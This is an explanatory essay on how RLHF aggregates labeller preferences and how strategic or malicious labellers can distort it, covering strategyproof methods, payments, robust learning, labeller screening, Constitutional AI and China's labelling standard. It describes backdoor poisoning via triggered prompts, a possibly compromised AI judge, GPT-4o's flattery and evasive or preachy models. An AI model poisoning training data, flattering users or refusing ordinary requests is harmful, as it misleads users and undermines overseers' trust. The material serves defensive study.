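In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that ordinary preference training combines people's judgements much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. The proof assumes that labellers compare every pair of answers equally often, that there is plenty of data and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Under these assumptions, the reward model ranks answers by their average win rate against the others.

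Suppose five labellers compare answers A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone is honest, A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and all of its comparisons with C, so its average is 80%. The two who prefer B can change the result by falsely ranking C above A.

| Answer | Average win rate, honest labels | After two labellers misreport |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% |
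| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 0% | 20% |

B now has the highest reward, although three of the five labellers still prefer A to B. The other two told the truth when comparing A with B and lied only about C, an answer nobody wanted.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, recommends methods that are harder to manipulate. It mentions Condorcet rules, which choose an answer that beats every other answer head to head. Answer A does this both before and after the lie, so this trick would fail. But other tricks work against Condorcet rules, and a theorem from the 1970s shows that no voting rule can block them all without serious drawbacks.

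### Exaggerating about something nobody cares about

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study $k$ labellers who want different things from one model. They describe each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of known features $\phi(x,y)$, such as its accuracy or length. Labeller $i$ has a list of weights $\theta_i$ for those features, and the reward that this labeller gets from an answer is

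$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

Each labeller judges $n$ pairs of answers chosen in advance. An honest labeller's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with their real weights, while a strategic labeller picks false weights and labels the pairs as if those were real. The method is strategyproof if honest labelling always gives a labeller at least as much expected reward from the finished model as any false weights would, whatever the other labellers do. The operator wants the model with the highest welfare, which is the average reward across all labellers.

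In one of their examples, the first labeller cares only about one feature and the second only about another, each with a weight of 1. Answer A has 0.5 of both features, and answer B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both labellers report honestly, A wins by a total reward of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeller pretends to dislike the second feature, with a weight of −1, A's total falls to 0.5, so B wins and the first labeller gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

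A single labeller can do far more damage by claiming to value a feature that nobody values. Suppose there are eleven labellers and the method accepts weights of up to 10. Ten labellers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 1. The eleventh cares only about mentions of a certain brand, also with a weight of 1, but claims to care only about semicolons, with a weight of 10.

| | Accurate answer | Answer full of semicolons |
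|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0 |
| Brand mentions | 0 | 0.01 |
| Semicolons | 0 | 0.99995 |
| Total reward, honest labels | 9.999 | 0.01 |
| Total reward after the false claim | 9.999 | 9.9995 |

The semicolon answer wins narrowly. The eleventh labeller gains 0.01, and the other ten lose almost everything. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that one strategic labeller can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

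The attack works because the honest labellers use only a tenth of the weight they are allowed. An operator could block it by scaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, but the lie in the two-labeller example would still work, with B winning by 0.53 to 0.50.

What a labeller can gain by misreporting also depends on how the operator combines the labels. The method under attack, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each labeller's weights separately and adds them up. Ordinary RLHF pools the labels first, then estimates a single set of weights. In pairwise labels, a labeller with a stronger preference chooses more consistently. If two answers differ by one unit of a feature, a labeller with a weight of 1 picks the preferred answer 73% of the time, and one with a weight of 10 does so almost always. If all eleven label pairs that differ in only one feature, pooled training gives accuracy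 a weight of about 0.90 and semicolons about 0.18, so the accurate answer wins easily. Pooling still allows lies like the one about answer C, but it limits what a single labeller gains by exaggerating.

### Why strategyproof training can serve people badly

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with $k$ labellers, every strategyproof method has a worst case in which it achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare. With 40 labellers, that is 2.5%. More data doesn't help, because the limit holds even if the operator knows exactly what each labeller reports.

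The proof turns an election into a training problem with one prompt, where each candidate is a possible answer. Each voter is a labeller who gets a reward of 1 from their first choice, slightly less than 1 from their second and almost nothing from the rest. If labellers can't gain by lying to the training method, then neither can voters in the election it decides.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves very few elections of this kind. If the rule involves no chance, it must either always elect the favourite of one fixed voter, a dictator, or never elect anyone outside a fixed pair of candidates. Both can go badly wrong:

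- Suppose the dictator ranks A first and B second, while everyone else ranks B first and A last. The method chooses A, which gives a total reward of about 1. B would have given nearly $k$.
- Suppose the method can only choose A or B, and everyone ranks both of them below several other answers. The total reward is then close to zero.

Adding randomness does not remove the limit. A later theorem by Gibbard shows that a strategyproof lottery can only mix dictators, where one labeller decides, and fixed pairs, where only two preset answers can be chosen. Suppose every labeller has a different favourite but all share a second choice. A randomly drawn dictator picks a personal favourite, worth about 1 to the group, while the shared second choice is worth nearly $k$. A fixed pair might include that second choice, but if there are enough possible answers, at least one will hardly ever be chosen this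 way. The proof uses a case where that answer is the shared second choice.

If rewards are never negative, picking a dictator at random guarantees at least $1/k$ of the best welfare, since each labeller has a $1/k$ chance of getting the answer they value most. A strategyproof method therefore can't guarantee more than this lottery unless the operator can rule out some kinds of disagreement. When labellers mostly agree, almost any of them would make a good dictator, so little welfare is lost.

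### Taking the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by assuming that the model can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The elections in the proof violate this assumption, because choosing one answer excludes the rest. When features are independent, the operator can settle each one separately, and the median becomes a good way to do it.

Suppose five labellers give jokes weights of −0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. The mean is 0.24 and the median is 0.3, so training on either would encourage jokes. If the first labeller reports −1 instead of −0.2, the mean falls to 0.08 but the median stays at 0.3. Any report below −1.4 would make the mean negative and train the model to avoid jokes. No report from this labeller can push the median below 0.3, and a report above 0.3 would raise it.

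Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this idea to noisy labels. A maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the set of weights that makes a labeller's choices most probable.

1. Estimate each labeller's weights separately from that person's labels.
2. Draw a confidence region around each estimate, large enough that it probably contains the weights the labeller used.
3. Take one possible set of weights from each region and find the median for every feature. Repeat this for all possible selections to get a set of plausible medians.
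4. Score each possible model by the lowest welfare it would have under any of those medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest such score.

Pessimism in the fourth step protects against models that look good only because the labels say little about them.

If the operator knew everyone's weights exactly, labellers could not gain by misreporting. The best model would raise every feature with a positive median weight as far as possible and lower every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median would matter. If the median weight on jokes is positive, for example, the model already jokes as much as it can. If it is negative, the honest weight of a labeller who likes jokes is already above it, and claiming a higher one would not move the median.

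With a limited number of labels, an estimate can land on the wrong side of zero by accident, so a labeller may gain a little by exaggerating to make the sign clear. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gain is no more than

$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\kappa_i$ is larger when the labeller's pairs cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method approximately strategyproof for this reason. They also bound how far its welfare falls short of the best possible:

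$$c\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} \;+\; c\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $\kappa^*$ measures how poorly the labels cover the best model's behaviour, taking the labeller whose labels cover it worst. The first part comes from using the median instead of the mean and shrinks as more labellers join. The second comes from estimating weights and grows with the number of labellers. If that number doubles, each labeller must judge about four times as many pairs to keep the second part from growing.

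At realistic sizes, the bound guarantees little. Without the constants, logarithms and coverage terms, its two parts come to 0.5 and 4 for 10 features and 40 labellers who each judge 1,000 pairs. Each labeller would have to judge 1.6 million pairs to bring the second part down to 0.1. The actual loss could be much smaller, but Kleine Buening and colleagues ran no experiments that would show whether it is.

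### What the median ignores

A median reflects how many people want something but not how strongly they want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants whose mostly well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. If 80% of users give this information a weight of −0.1 and the other 20% give it a weight of 3, the mean is 0.52, so the best model for the group mentions the grants. The median is −0.1, so a model trained with the median method leaves them out, as a model trained on preferences in the ordinary way might too.

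Hiring more labellers from the same population would not close this gap. The first part of the welfare bound shrinks only if the median approaches the mean as the group grows. This happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a minority feels strongly.

The same property could protect against a labeller with a harmful goal. If one labeller out of five wants a model to obey harmful requests whenever a secret phrase appears, and the others give the phrase no weight, the median weight is zero. But this would work only if the phrase were among the known features and the other labellers judged prompts that contain it, which they don't in Rando and Tramèr's backdoor attack.

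Strategyproof training also does nothing to change sincere preferences. If most labellers prefer harmful advice, the method encourages them to report this accurately.

### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, keep people from exaggerating by asking them for less information. They assume that rewards are linear in known features, and summarise a finished model by its impact, a list of numbers from which anyone's welfare can be calculated once their weights are known.

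One of their strategyproof methods holds a separate vote on each question the model will face. Each person chooses between two answers, so they can't claim to care ten times as much as everyone else. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when there are at least three options. Majority voting would still leave out the Pell Grants, though, since it also ignores how strongly people feel.

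Their other method is the random dictator from the previous proof. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that an operator needn't hold a lottery, because a single model can have the same expected impact.

They leave aside the problem of inferring people's preferences from noisy labels, which Kleine Buening and colleagues found so demanding. An operator also can't hold a vote on every question in advance, so it would have to predict most votes from a sample.

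### Charging people for their influence

Payments offer another way around the limit, because they change what a person gains from a lie. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider several groups, such as hospitals in one city, that pay a provider to tune a model they will share. Each group reports its size and a reward model that represents its preferences. The provider trains the model with the highest total reward, minus a penalty for drift, and charges each group for the loss that its participation causes the others:

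$$\text{payment}_i = W_{-i}(\text{model trained without } i) - W_{-i}(\text{model trained with } i)$$

where $W_{-i}$ is the training objective with group $i$'s own reward left out. This extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, which economists developed for auctions and public projects.

For example, suppose a hospital values model X at 6 and model Y at 4, while the other groups together value X at 6 and Y at 9. Ignoring the drift penalty, Y wins by 13 to 12, and the hospital pays nothing because Y would have won without it. If the hospital claims to value X at 10, X wins by 16 to 13. But the others lose 3, so the hospital must pay 3, which leaves it with 6 − 3 = 3 instead of the 4 it would have got from Y.

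Calculating the exact payments requires an extra training run for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The provider can compare models saved during the main run, which needs no extra runs but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. It can also stop the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

This suits organisations that are buying a service, but not hired labellers, who expect the operator to pay them. A wealthy group with a harmful goal might also accept the charge. Groups can cheat together too. If two groups greatly exaggerate how much they value X, neither changes the outcome alone, so both pay nothing.

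An operator can instead pay labellers for honest judgements. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to peer prediction, which rewards truthful answers by comparing them with other people's when nobody knows the correct answer. Such a bonus should work on a labeller tempted to rush, but one who cares more about the model than about the money would still have a reason to lie.

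### Giving more weight to accurate labellers

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. Labellers report how likely they think it is that one answer is better than another. The operator later learns from customers' experience which answer was better, and multiplies each labeller's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times \text{average squared error}$$

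where $\alpha$ controls how harshly the method punishes mistakes. Honesty pays because squared error is lowest, on average, when people report what they believe. A labeller who is 70% sure has an expected squared error of 0.21 after reporting 70% and 0.30 after reporting 100%. With five labellers, 100 rounds and the value of $\alpha$ that Hao and Duan recommend, about 0.12, a labeller who was always honest in this way would finish with about three times the weight of one who always claimed to be certain.

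Over time the method does nearly as well as the best single labeller, while Hao and Duan prove that simple averaging can keep falling short. They also claim that the median fails to make labellers honest, which seems to contradict Kleine Buening and colleagues, but the two teams assume different motives. Hao and Duan's labellers want the operator to use their own reports, so under a median rule they all try to guess where the middle will be. Kleine Buening and colleagues' labellers care about how the finished model behaves, which seems closer to the motive of someone with a political or commercial goal.

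Hao and Duan's method also needs a trustworthy outcome to compare reports with. If the operator had used thumbs-up ratings to judge GPT-4o's flattering answers, labellers who correctly predicted that users would like flattery would have gained influence. A saboteur could also gain influence by judging ordinary answers well, then misreport on a few that matter.

### Tolerating a corrupted share of the data

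*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed to withstand corrupted data, without trying to make labellers honest. It assumes that an attacker has seen the whole dataset and changed up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of it, including the labels and the features of the answers. The method can be used without knowing who gave each label or why, so it covers both careless and malicious labellers.

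In the simplest version, the operator fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction $\varepsilon$ of labels that it fits worst, and refits it to the rest. The operator repeats this until the fit stops improving. A second algorithm, also built to withstand corrupted data, then uses the reward model to choose how the AI model should behave.

The strength of this protection depends on how well the data covers the possible behaviours. With even coverage of every feature, the bound on the worst-case loss is nearly proportional to $\varepsilon$, so cutting the corrupted share from 4% to 1% reduces the bound to about a quarter of its original value. Under weaker conditions, the bound scales with the square root or even the fourth root of $\varepsilon$, and the same cut reduces it only to a half or about 70%.

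If no honest labels contradict a backdoor, the reward model may fit the poisoned labels very well, and the operator would then discard honest but unusual judgements instead. This doesn't break the guarantee, which requires clean data about the features that matter, but the guarantee offers little protection against backdoors, the attack in which a labeller would be hardest to catch.

### When the assumptions fail

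| Method | Must know who gave each label | Also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Median of labellers' weights | Yes | Known features that the model can change independently |
| Payments | Yes, by group | Extra training runs and groups willing to pay |
| Past accuracy | Yes | Reliable outcomes to check reports against |
| Setting aside the worst-fitting labels | No | Known features, good coverage and a limit on the corrupted share |

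The requirement for features is the hardest to meet for a language model, because nobody has a short list of qualities that explains every judgement of an answer. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that a richer set of features can represent more complicated preferences but requires more labels. Llama 2 7B represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If an operator used these as the features, a labeller would have to judge many thousands of pairs before the estimate of their weights was reliable. Features of an answer also aren't independent, since a model can't make the same answer both more detailed and much shorter.

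With ratings as sparse as BlenderBot 3's, there would be too little data to estimate each person's weights. A median would also count each of a troll's accounts as a separate person.

Strategyproof methods discourage individuals from lying, but not groups from colluding. In the jokes example, the first labeller needs two accomplices to make the median negative. If honest labellers favoured jokes three to two, one accomplice from the majority would be enough. The median therefore needs more than an honest majority, because on each feature the honest labellers who agree must outnumber everyone on the other side, including honest opponents.

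All of this assumes that labellers have stable preferences to report or conceal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in two datasets, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A labeller whose judgements change from week to week may be misreporting strategically, or may never have had a firm opinion.

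### Experiments with language models

Sun and colleagues tested their payments with Llama 2 7B. In one task, a group that wanted harmless answers shared a model with a group that wanted funny ones. In another, the groups disagreed about what makes a good summary. To save computing time, they trained one model for each goal, then chose among blends of those models. Without payments, a group did better by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, a group did best by reporting honestly in every case they tested.

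Hao and Duan used direct preference optimisation to train a model on summaries of Reddit posts. Their method outperformed both the average and the median, but they generated the labellers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so the experiment is mainly a test of the mathematics.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional preference learning, which detects disagreement by predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They trained reward models on Anthropic data in which some labellers had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, then tried prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Judging answers by the bottom of their predicted range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But judging answers this way doesn't remove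 the incentive to lie and may add to it, because a few labellers who pretend to hate an answer could lower the bottom of its range.

Work from 2026 comes closer to real preferences and real models but does not test dishonest labellers. Wojtowicz and colleagues used people's actual preferences about chatbot answers, kidney allocation, food charity and trolley problems to illustrate who gains and loses under different methods. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to the evaluation and training of language models, with the aim of keeping the models truthful rather than the people who rate them. It proves that honest answers score best if all participants start from the same expectations, or if the pool of participants and judges is large and varied enough.

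No one yet knows how often labellers misreport for strategic reasons. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes labellers as strategic once they understand how their labels will be combined. A contractor who sees only the pairs of responses they are assigned would struggle to work out which lie would help, but hospitals negotiating over a shared model would know the rules for combining labels and who their rivals are.

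## Screening labellers, written principles and official rules

Strategyproof methods try to give every labeller a reason to be honest. Operators usually start with the simpler step of choosing their labellers carefully. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes two standard tests. One compares labellers with each other on the same examples. The other compares them with experts, and operators keep only the labellers who often agree with the experts.

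### How OpenAI chose its labellers

OpenAI gave candidates four tests before they could label data for InstructGPT, as Ouyang and colleagues describe.

| Test | What OpenAI looked at | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive speech | Whether the candidate flagged the same toxic, sexual, violent or political text as the researchers | 75% agreement |
| Ranking | Whether the candidate ranked answers in the same order as the researchers | 75% agreement |
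| Writing | The candidate's own answers to delicate prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7 | 6 |
| Self-assessment | The topics and cultural groups for which the candidate felt able to recognise sensitive speech | None |

The cutoffs were not strict, and researchers used their judgement to make the final choice from anonymised results. OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups. It could not legally hire people based on their background, so it asked candidates about their knowledge instead.

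Tests like these remove careless people, because someone who picks answers at random would agree with the researchers on only about half of the comparisons. But the tests also favour people who think like the researchers, which Casper and colleagues call "a clear selection effect".

Suppose 60% of the test questions have a clear answer and the other 40% depend on values. Every careful candidate matches the researchers' answers on 90% of the clear questions. On the rest, candidates who share the researchers' values match them 80% of the time, and those who don't match them 40% of the time. The first group scores 86% overall and the second 70%, so a 75% cutoff would reject the second group even though both were equally careful. A saboteur who can guess what the researchers want would also score 86% and pass.

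Even researchers may not meet such a standard. In an earlier experiment with summaries, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

OpenAI found little sign that screening had changed the result. It hired a second group of labellers from the same agencies without testing them, and used none of their labels for training. This group preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor, GPT-3, about as often as the screened labellers did. Its members also agreed with one another slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73% for the screened labellers, so screening had not produced an unusually uniform team.

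This is weaker evidence than it looks. The screened labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and people with very different values could agree on such a one-sided comparison. Ouyang and colleagues say more work is needed on questions where people disagree, which is where a selection effect would matter most.

The researchers' views also influenced the model through the instructions they gave labellers, sometimes in ways they had not intended. OpenAI told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT then sometimes hedged on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction partly caused this. For example, when asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to be sure of the outcome.

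### Known answers and second opinions

A labeller who passes a hiring test may still work badly or dishonestly afterwards. To catch this, an operator can mix in gold-standard questions, which are comparisons it already has a trusted answer to, without telling labellers which ones they are. A labeller who starts clicking at random or reversing labels will soon get too many of these wrong.

Careful people would disagree about many comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave the labelling company Scale AI about 100 of their own comparisons as examples. They found that the lack of a clear right answer, especially between similar texts, still made it harder for Scale to check its workers. A labeller planting a backdoor would pass the gold-standard questions anyway, by judging honestly whenever the trigger is absent.

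The same researchers call it "perilous" to have the people who trained a model also evaluate the finished version. If those people share a bias, the model will probably have learned it, and they will rate the model highly for it.

Asking several people to judge the same pair helps more. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labellers' disagreements with the researchers had been independent, agreement would have risen to about 81%. The shortfall suggests that some pairs were close calls or that the labellers had preferences in common that the researchers didn't share. Leaving out the workers with the lowest agreement rates did not help, which casts doubt on whether screening for agreement improves the data much.

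A majority vote limits a saboteur more than these figures suggest. Suppose two honest labellers and one attacker judge a pair of answers, and each honest labeller prefers the safe answer 90% of the time. Both will choose it in 81% of cases, so the harmful answer wins in only 19%, compared with 100% if the attacker judged alone.

Collecting three ratings instead of one is more expensive because it takes three times as much work. Ouyang and colleagues say that, to save money, they had most of InstructGPT's comparisons labelled by only one contractor each.

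### Separating prompt writers from raters

Rando and Tramèr suggest defending against their backdoor attack by having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Anthropic had not tried this for the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, because having one person do both had already given good results.

The change would remove the attacker's main advantage, which is that no honest rater ever judges a prompt with the trigger. Suppose 5% of the raters are accomplices and the operator assigns raters at random. Accomplices would then judge only about 5% of the triggered prompts. If honest raters prefer the safe answer 90% of the time, that answer would win about 86% of the triggered comparisons. The reward model would learn that the trigger makes little difference, and the operator would not need to know that a trigger existed. By the calculation in the first section, more than 44% of the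 raters would need to be accomplices to reverse the result.

Random assignment works less well in a small specialist team. If only three labellers read a language and two of them collude, each will be assigned about half of the other's prompts, which is more than they need for the scheme to work.

OpenAI also used only customers' prompts in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, although labellers wrote some of the prompts for the reward model. OpenAI doesn't describe this separation as a security measure, but to get a trigger into the reinforcement learning stage, a labeller would also have had to submit prompts as a customer. The limit of 200 prompts per account would have capped each account at about 0.6% of that stage's prompts.

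None of these measures helps if somebody else does the labeller's work. Casper and colleagues warn that workers increasingly hand their tasks to chatbots. An operator may then get a chatbot's opinions instead of those of the person it screened, and two raters who consult the same chatbot will agree without having judged independently. Low pay probably makes this more tempting. Casper and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour for mentally and emotionally demanding work. They also recommend protecting important training runs from intruders, who could change labels without taking any hiring test.

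### Replacing votes with written principles

An operator can also take some judgements away from labellers. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model at Anthropic to be harmless without any human labels identifying harmful answers. They wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had AI models apply them.

The method starts with a model that Anthropic had trained only on human judgements of helpfulness, so the model would often help with harmful requests. It then has seven steps.

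1. The helpful model answers a prompt that is meant to provoke harmful behaviour. Asked for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. The researchers ask the model to criticise its answer under a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. It points out that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer to remove the problem. It goes through four rounds of criticism and rewriting, with a new random draw each time.
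4. The researchers fine-tune a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each harmful prompt.
6. A judging model compares the two answers under a principle from another list of 16. One of these asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".
7. The researchers train a reward model on these judgements, mixed with human judgements of helpfulness, and use it for reinforcement learning in the usual way.

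The judging model provides more than a vote. If it gives the two options probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, the label for answer A is

$$P = \frac{p_A}{p_A+p_B}$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, produce a label of 75%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.10. When the researchers had the judge write out its reasoning first, its labels were almost all close to 0% or 100%, and training on them made the finished model's answers more extreme. They therefore limited such labels to between 40% and 60%. A label of 60% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.41, so no single judgement could change the model very much.

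The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the work dates from 2022 and the largest model had 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held conversations with pairs of models and chose the better replies. They rated the models trained on AI judgements as more harmless than the ones trained on human labels. The models trained on AI judgements also hardly ever dodged sensitive questions, which the others often did. But too much training made them preachy, and they sometimes added that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

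The comparison was somewhat biased towards the new method. Anthropic had trained the older models on labels from crowdworkers who chose the more harmless answer, which was often an evasive one. For the final test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer an explained refusal to an evasion if both were equally harmless. They therefore judged the older models by a standard those models had not been trained to meet.

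### Whether written principles remove the threat

In Constitutional AI, labellers don't choose which answer is more harmless, so an attacker can't exploit that choice as Rando and Tramèr's attacker did. A labeller's trigger is also rarer, because models write most of the prompts. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the roughly 674,000 harmful prompts used in the reinforcement learning stage. If one person wrote 5% of the human prompts and put a trigger in each, it would appear in about 0.3% of the total. This lower share may not protect the model if an attack depends on the number of poisoned prompts rather than their share, which is still an open question for preference training.

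People still supplied 43% of the comparisons that trained the reward model (135,296 of roughly 318,000). They judged helpfulness, and a labeller could use those judgements to reward compliance with a harmful request whenever the trigger appeared. The AI judgements might outweigh those labels, but only if the AI judge saw prompts with the same trigger.

The judge could be compromised. When Bai and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning, they used the helpful model, which had learned from human labels. If one of those labellers had planted a backdoor, the judge might have favoured harmful answers whenever a prompt contained the trigger. No honest majority could have outvoted it, because one model made all the judgements about harm. Bai and colleagues report no such attack, so this is only a possibility. Casper and colleagues object more generally that the method needs a well-behaved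 judge, which somebody has to train, to produce a well-behaved model.

The people who write the principles gain the most influence. With 16 principles and 182,831 AI judgements, each principle decides about 11,400 comparisons, whereas Rando and Tramèr needed only 212 reversed labels to mislead their reward models about triggered prompts. Drawing a principle at random for each comparison offers some protection against a person who tampers with a single principle, but none against the people who write all 16. Suppose 15 principles lead the judge to choose the safe answer 90% of the time, and someone rewrites the sixteenth so that it always favours the harmful one. The safe answer would still win 84% of the comparisons, and an intruder would have to rewrite eight principles to make the harmful answer win most of them.

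Bai and colleagues admit that their choice of principles was fairly ad hoc and say more people should help choose them in future. They also argue that every developer of a general AI system has to choose some principles, even if it keeps them hidden. This seems right, and xAI's instructions to its tutors are an example. A short list of principles is at least easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody can read and summarise.

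Reading the list of principles may still reveal little about the model. "Wise" and "ethical" mean different things to different people, so a principle that uses them leaves much of the decision to the judging model. An outsider would also need to see a sample of the judgements to find out how the judging model applied the principle.

### China's rules for data labelling

Official rules can require checks that an operator might otherwise skip to save money. China's State Administration for Market Regulation and the country's standards agency issued a national standard for data labelling, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. It names data poisoning as one of the main risks in labelling and explicitly covers preference labels. The "GB/T" in its number marks it as recommended, not compulsory.

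The standard's drafters included China's national computer emergency response centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, universities, and companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud. The standard distinguishes functional labels, which teach a model to do a task, from safety labels, which teach it to answer safely.

| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Training | Labellers pass an exam on the labelling rules, relevant laws and how to recognise risky content. They retrain regularly or when the rules change significantly, and those who fail lose permission to work. |
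| Roles | Labellers judge the data, reviewers check it, arbitrators settle disagreements and supervisors make spot checks. The same person should not both label and review in one task. |
| Safety labels | At least one reviewer approves every item. If more than 5% of the items fail the safety check, the organisation discards the batch. |
| Functional labels | People check a sample from every batch and discard the whole batch if they find illegal or harmful content. |
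| Records | The platform logs each user's actions. Corrections show who made the original label, who changed it, when, and what both versions were. |

These rules would make Rando and Tramèr's attack much harder. In safety data, the preferred answer must not contain risky content, so a reviewer should reject any pair in which the labeller preferred the harmful answer, even if the reviewer doesn't recognise the trigger. The attacker would need a careless reviewer or an accomplice.

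Functional labels get weaker protection, because the standard does not say how large the sample should be. If 0.5% of a large batch is bad, a random sample of 100 items has a 61% chance of containing no bad items. If 5% is bad, that chance is below 1%. The checker also has to recognise a bad item, and insults are easier to recognise than insecure code. A malicious labeller could also exploit the penalty, since one openly illegal answer might make the organisation throw away everyone else's work in the same batch.

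The standard applies to organised labelling projects and doesn't mention ratings from the public. It would therefore do little about trolls, or about the well-meaning users who rewarded flattery.

The final text is less strict than the draft that China published for comment in April 2024, SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024). The draft said nobody should have more than one role in the same task. The final version separates only labelling from review, so it doesn't expressly prevent a labeller from arbitrating a dispute over their own label. The draft also said safety labels should make up at least 30% of the labels for fine-tuning. The final version recommends at least 3% of all labels, and at least 200 for each type of risk.

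### Rules that also pass on the state's goals

This standard defines "safety" more broadly than most readers outside China would expect. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the draft, the definition includes censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably.

Some of the standard's examples are uncontroversial. In one, the preferred answer refuses to help someone download pirated software. In another, it explains why a perpetual motion machine can't work. In a third, the rejected answer tells a traveller who asked for an introduction to Beijing to visit Nanjing instead. But under the same procedure, a reviewer who follows the rules has to reject a labeller's preference for an accurate answer that criticises the Party. A labeller who doesn't learn to recognise such content may fail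 the next exam.

Separating the roles makes a content rule more effective, whatever its purpose. Suppose 20% of labellers and 20% of reviewers ignore a rule, and the operator pairs them at random. A label that breaks the rule gets past both only 4% of the time. This protects well against instructions for making a poison, but with a rule against criticising the government, it removes nearly all the honest dissent that might otherwise have reached the model.

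xAI's instructions had a similar effect on its tutors, but a company's preferences apply only to its own products. A national standard can influence labelling at many competing companies at once, so users may find it harder to switch to a model with a different view. On the other hand, anyone can read the Chinese standard, whereas xAI's instructions became public only through a leak. Companies still write their own detailed labelling rules under the standard, which doesn't require them to publish those.

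SAMR's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a companion standard on AI services, lists the risks that labellers must learn. It is uncertain how closely companies follow such rules. In a note to its translation of the standard, CSET says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter parts, because competition is fierce and companies release new models quickly.

### What operators could disclose

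Outsiders can judge a company's safeguards only if the company describes them. Casper and colleagues proposed a list of details that developers using RLHF for high-stakes or safety-critical purposes should give to the public, to auditors or to both. The following items bear most directly on feedback providers with harmful goals:

- how the developer selected and trained its evaluators, which could reveal whether they were malicious, unrepresentative or unable to do the job;
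- what it did to prevent poisoning, if it collected examples from a public application;
- how it checked the quality of the feedback and the agreement between raters;
- how the reward model treats disagreement, for instance as noise;
- what internal and external audits found, and how the developer plans to notice and correct failures after release.

Publishing all of this could help a saboteur adapt to the checks, for example by revealing how often gold-standard questions appear or what pattern of votes leads to dismissal. Casper and colleagues say developers can describe most safety measures without giving away details that others could misuse, and can show the rest privately to auditors. A company could reasonably publish how it selects labellers while keeping its fraud checks confidential.

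The list has no separate item for the labellers' instructions, although Casper and colleagues call the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice". Outsiders would have needed such instructions to assess what xAI told its tutors. The list also omits how much weight each reward has when a developer combines several, which outsiders would have needed to find out how much users' ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

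The Chinese standard relies on private assessment. Its last chapter lists the records an assessor should inspect, including training materials, exam results, task assignments, arbitration decisions and platform logs. These records could show that every labeller passed the exam and that a second person reviewed every safety label. But the assessor checks them against the standard and has no reason to question the content rules themselves.

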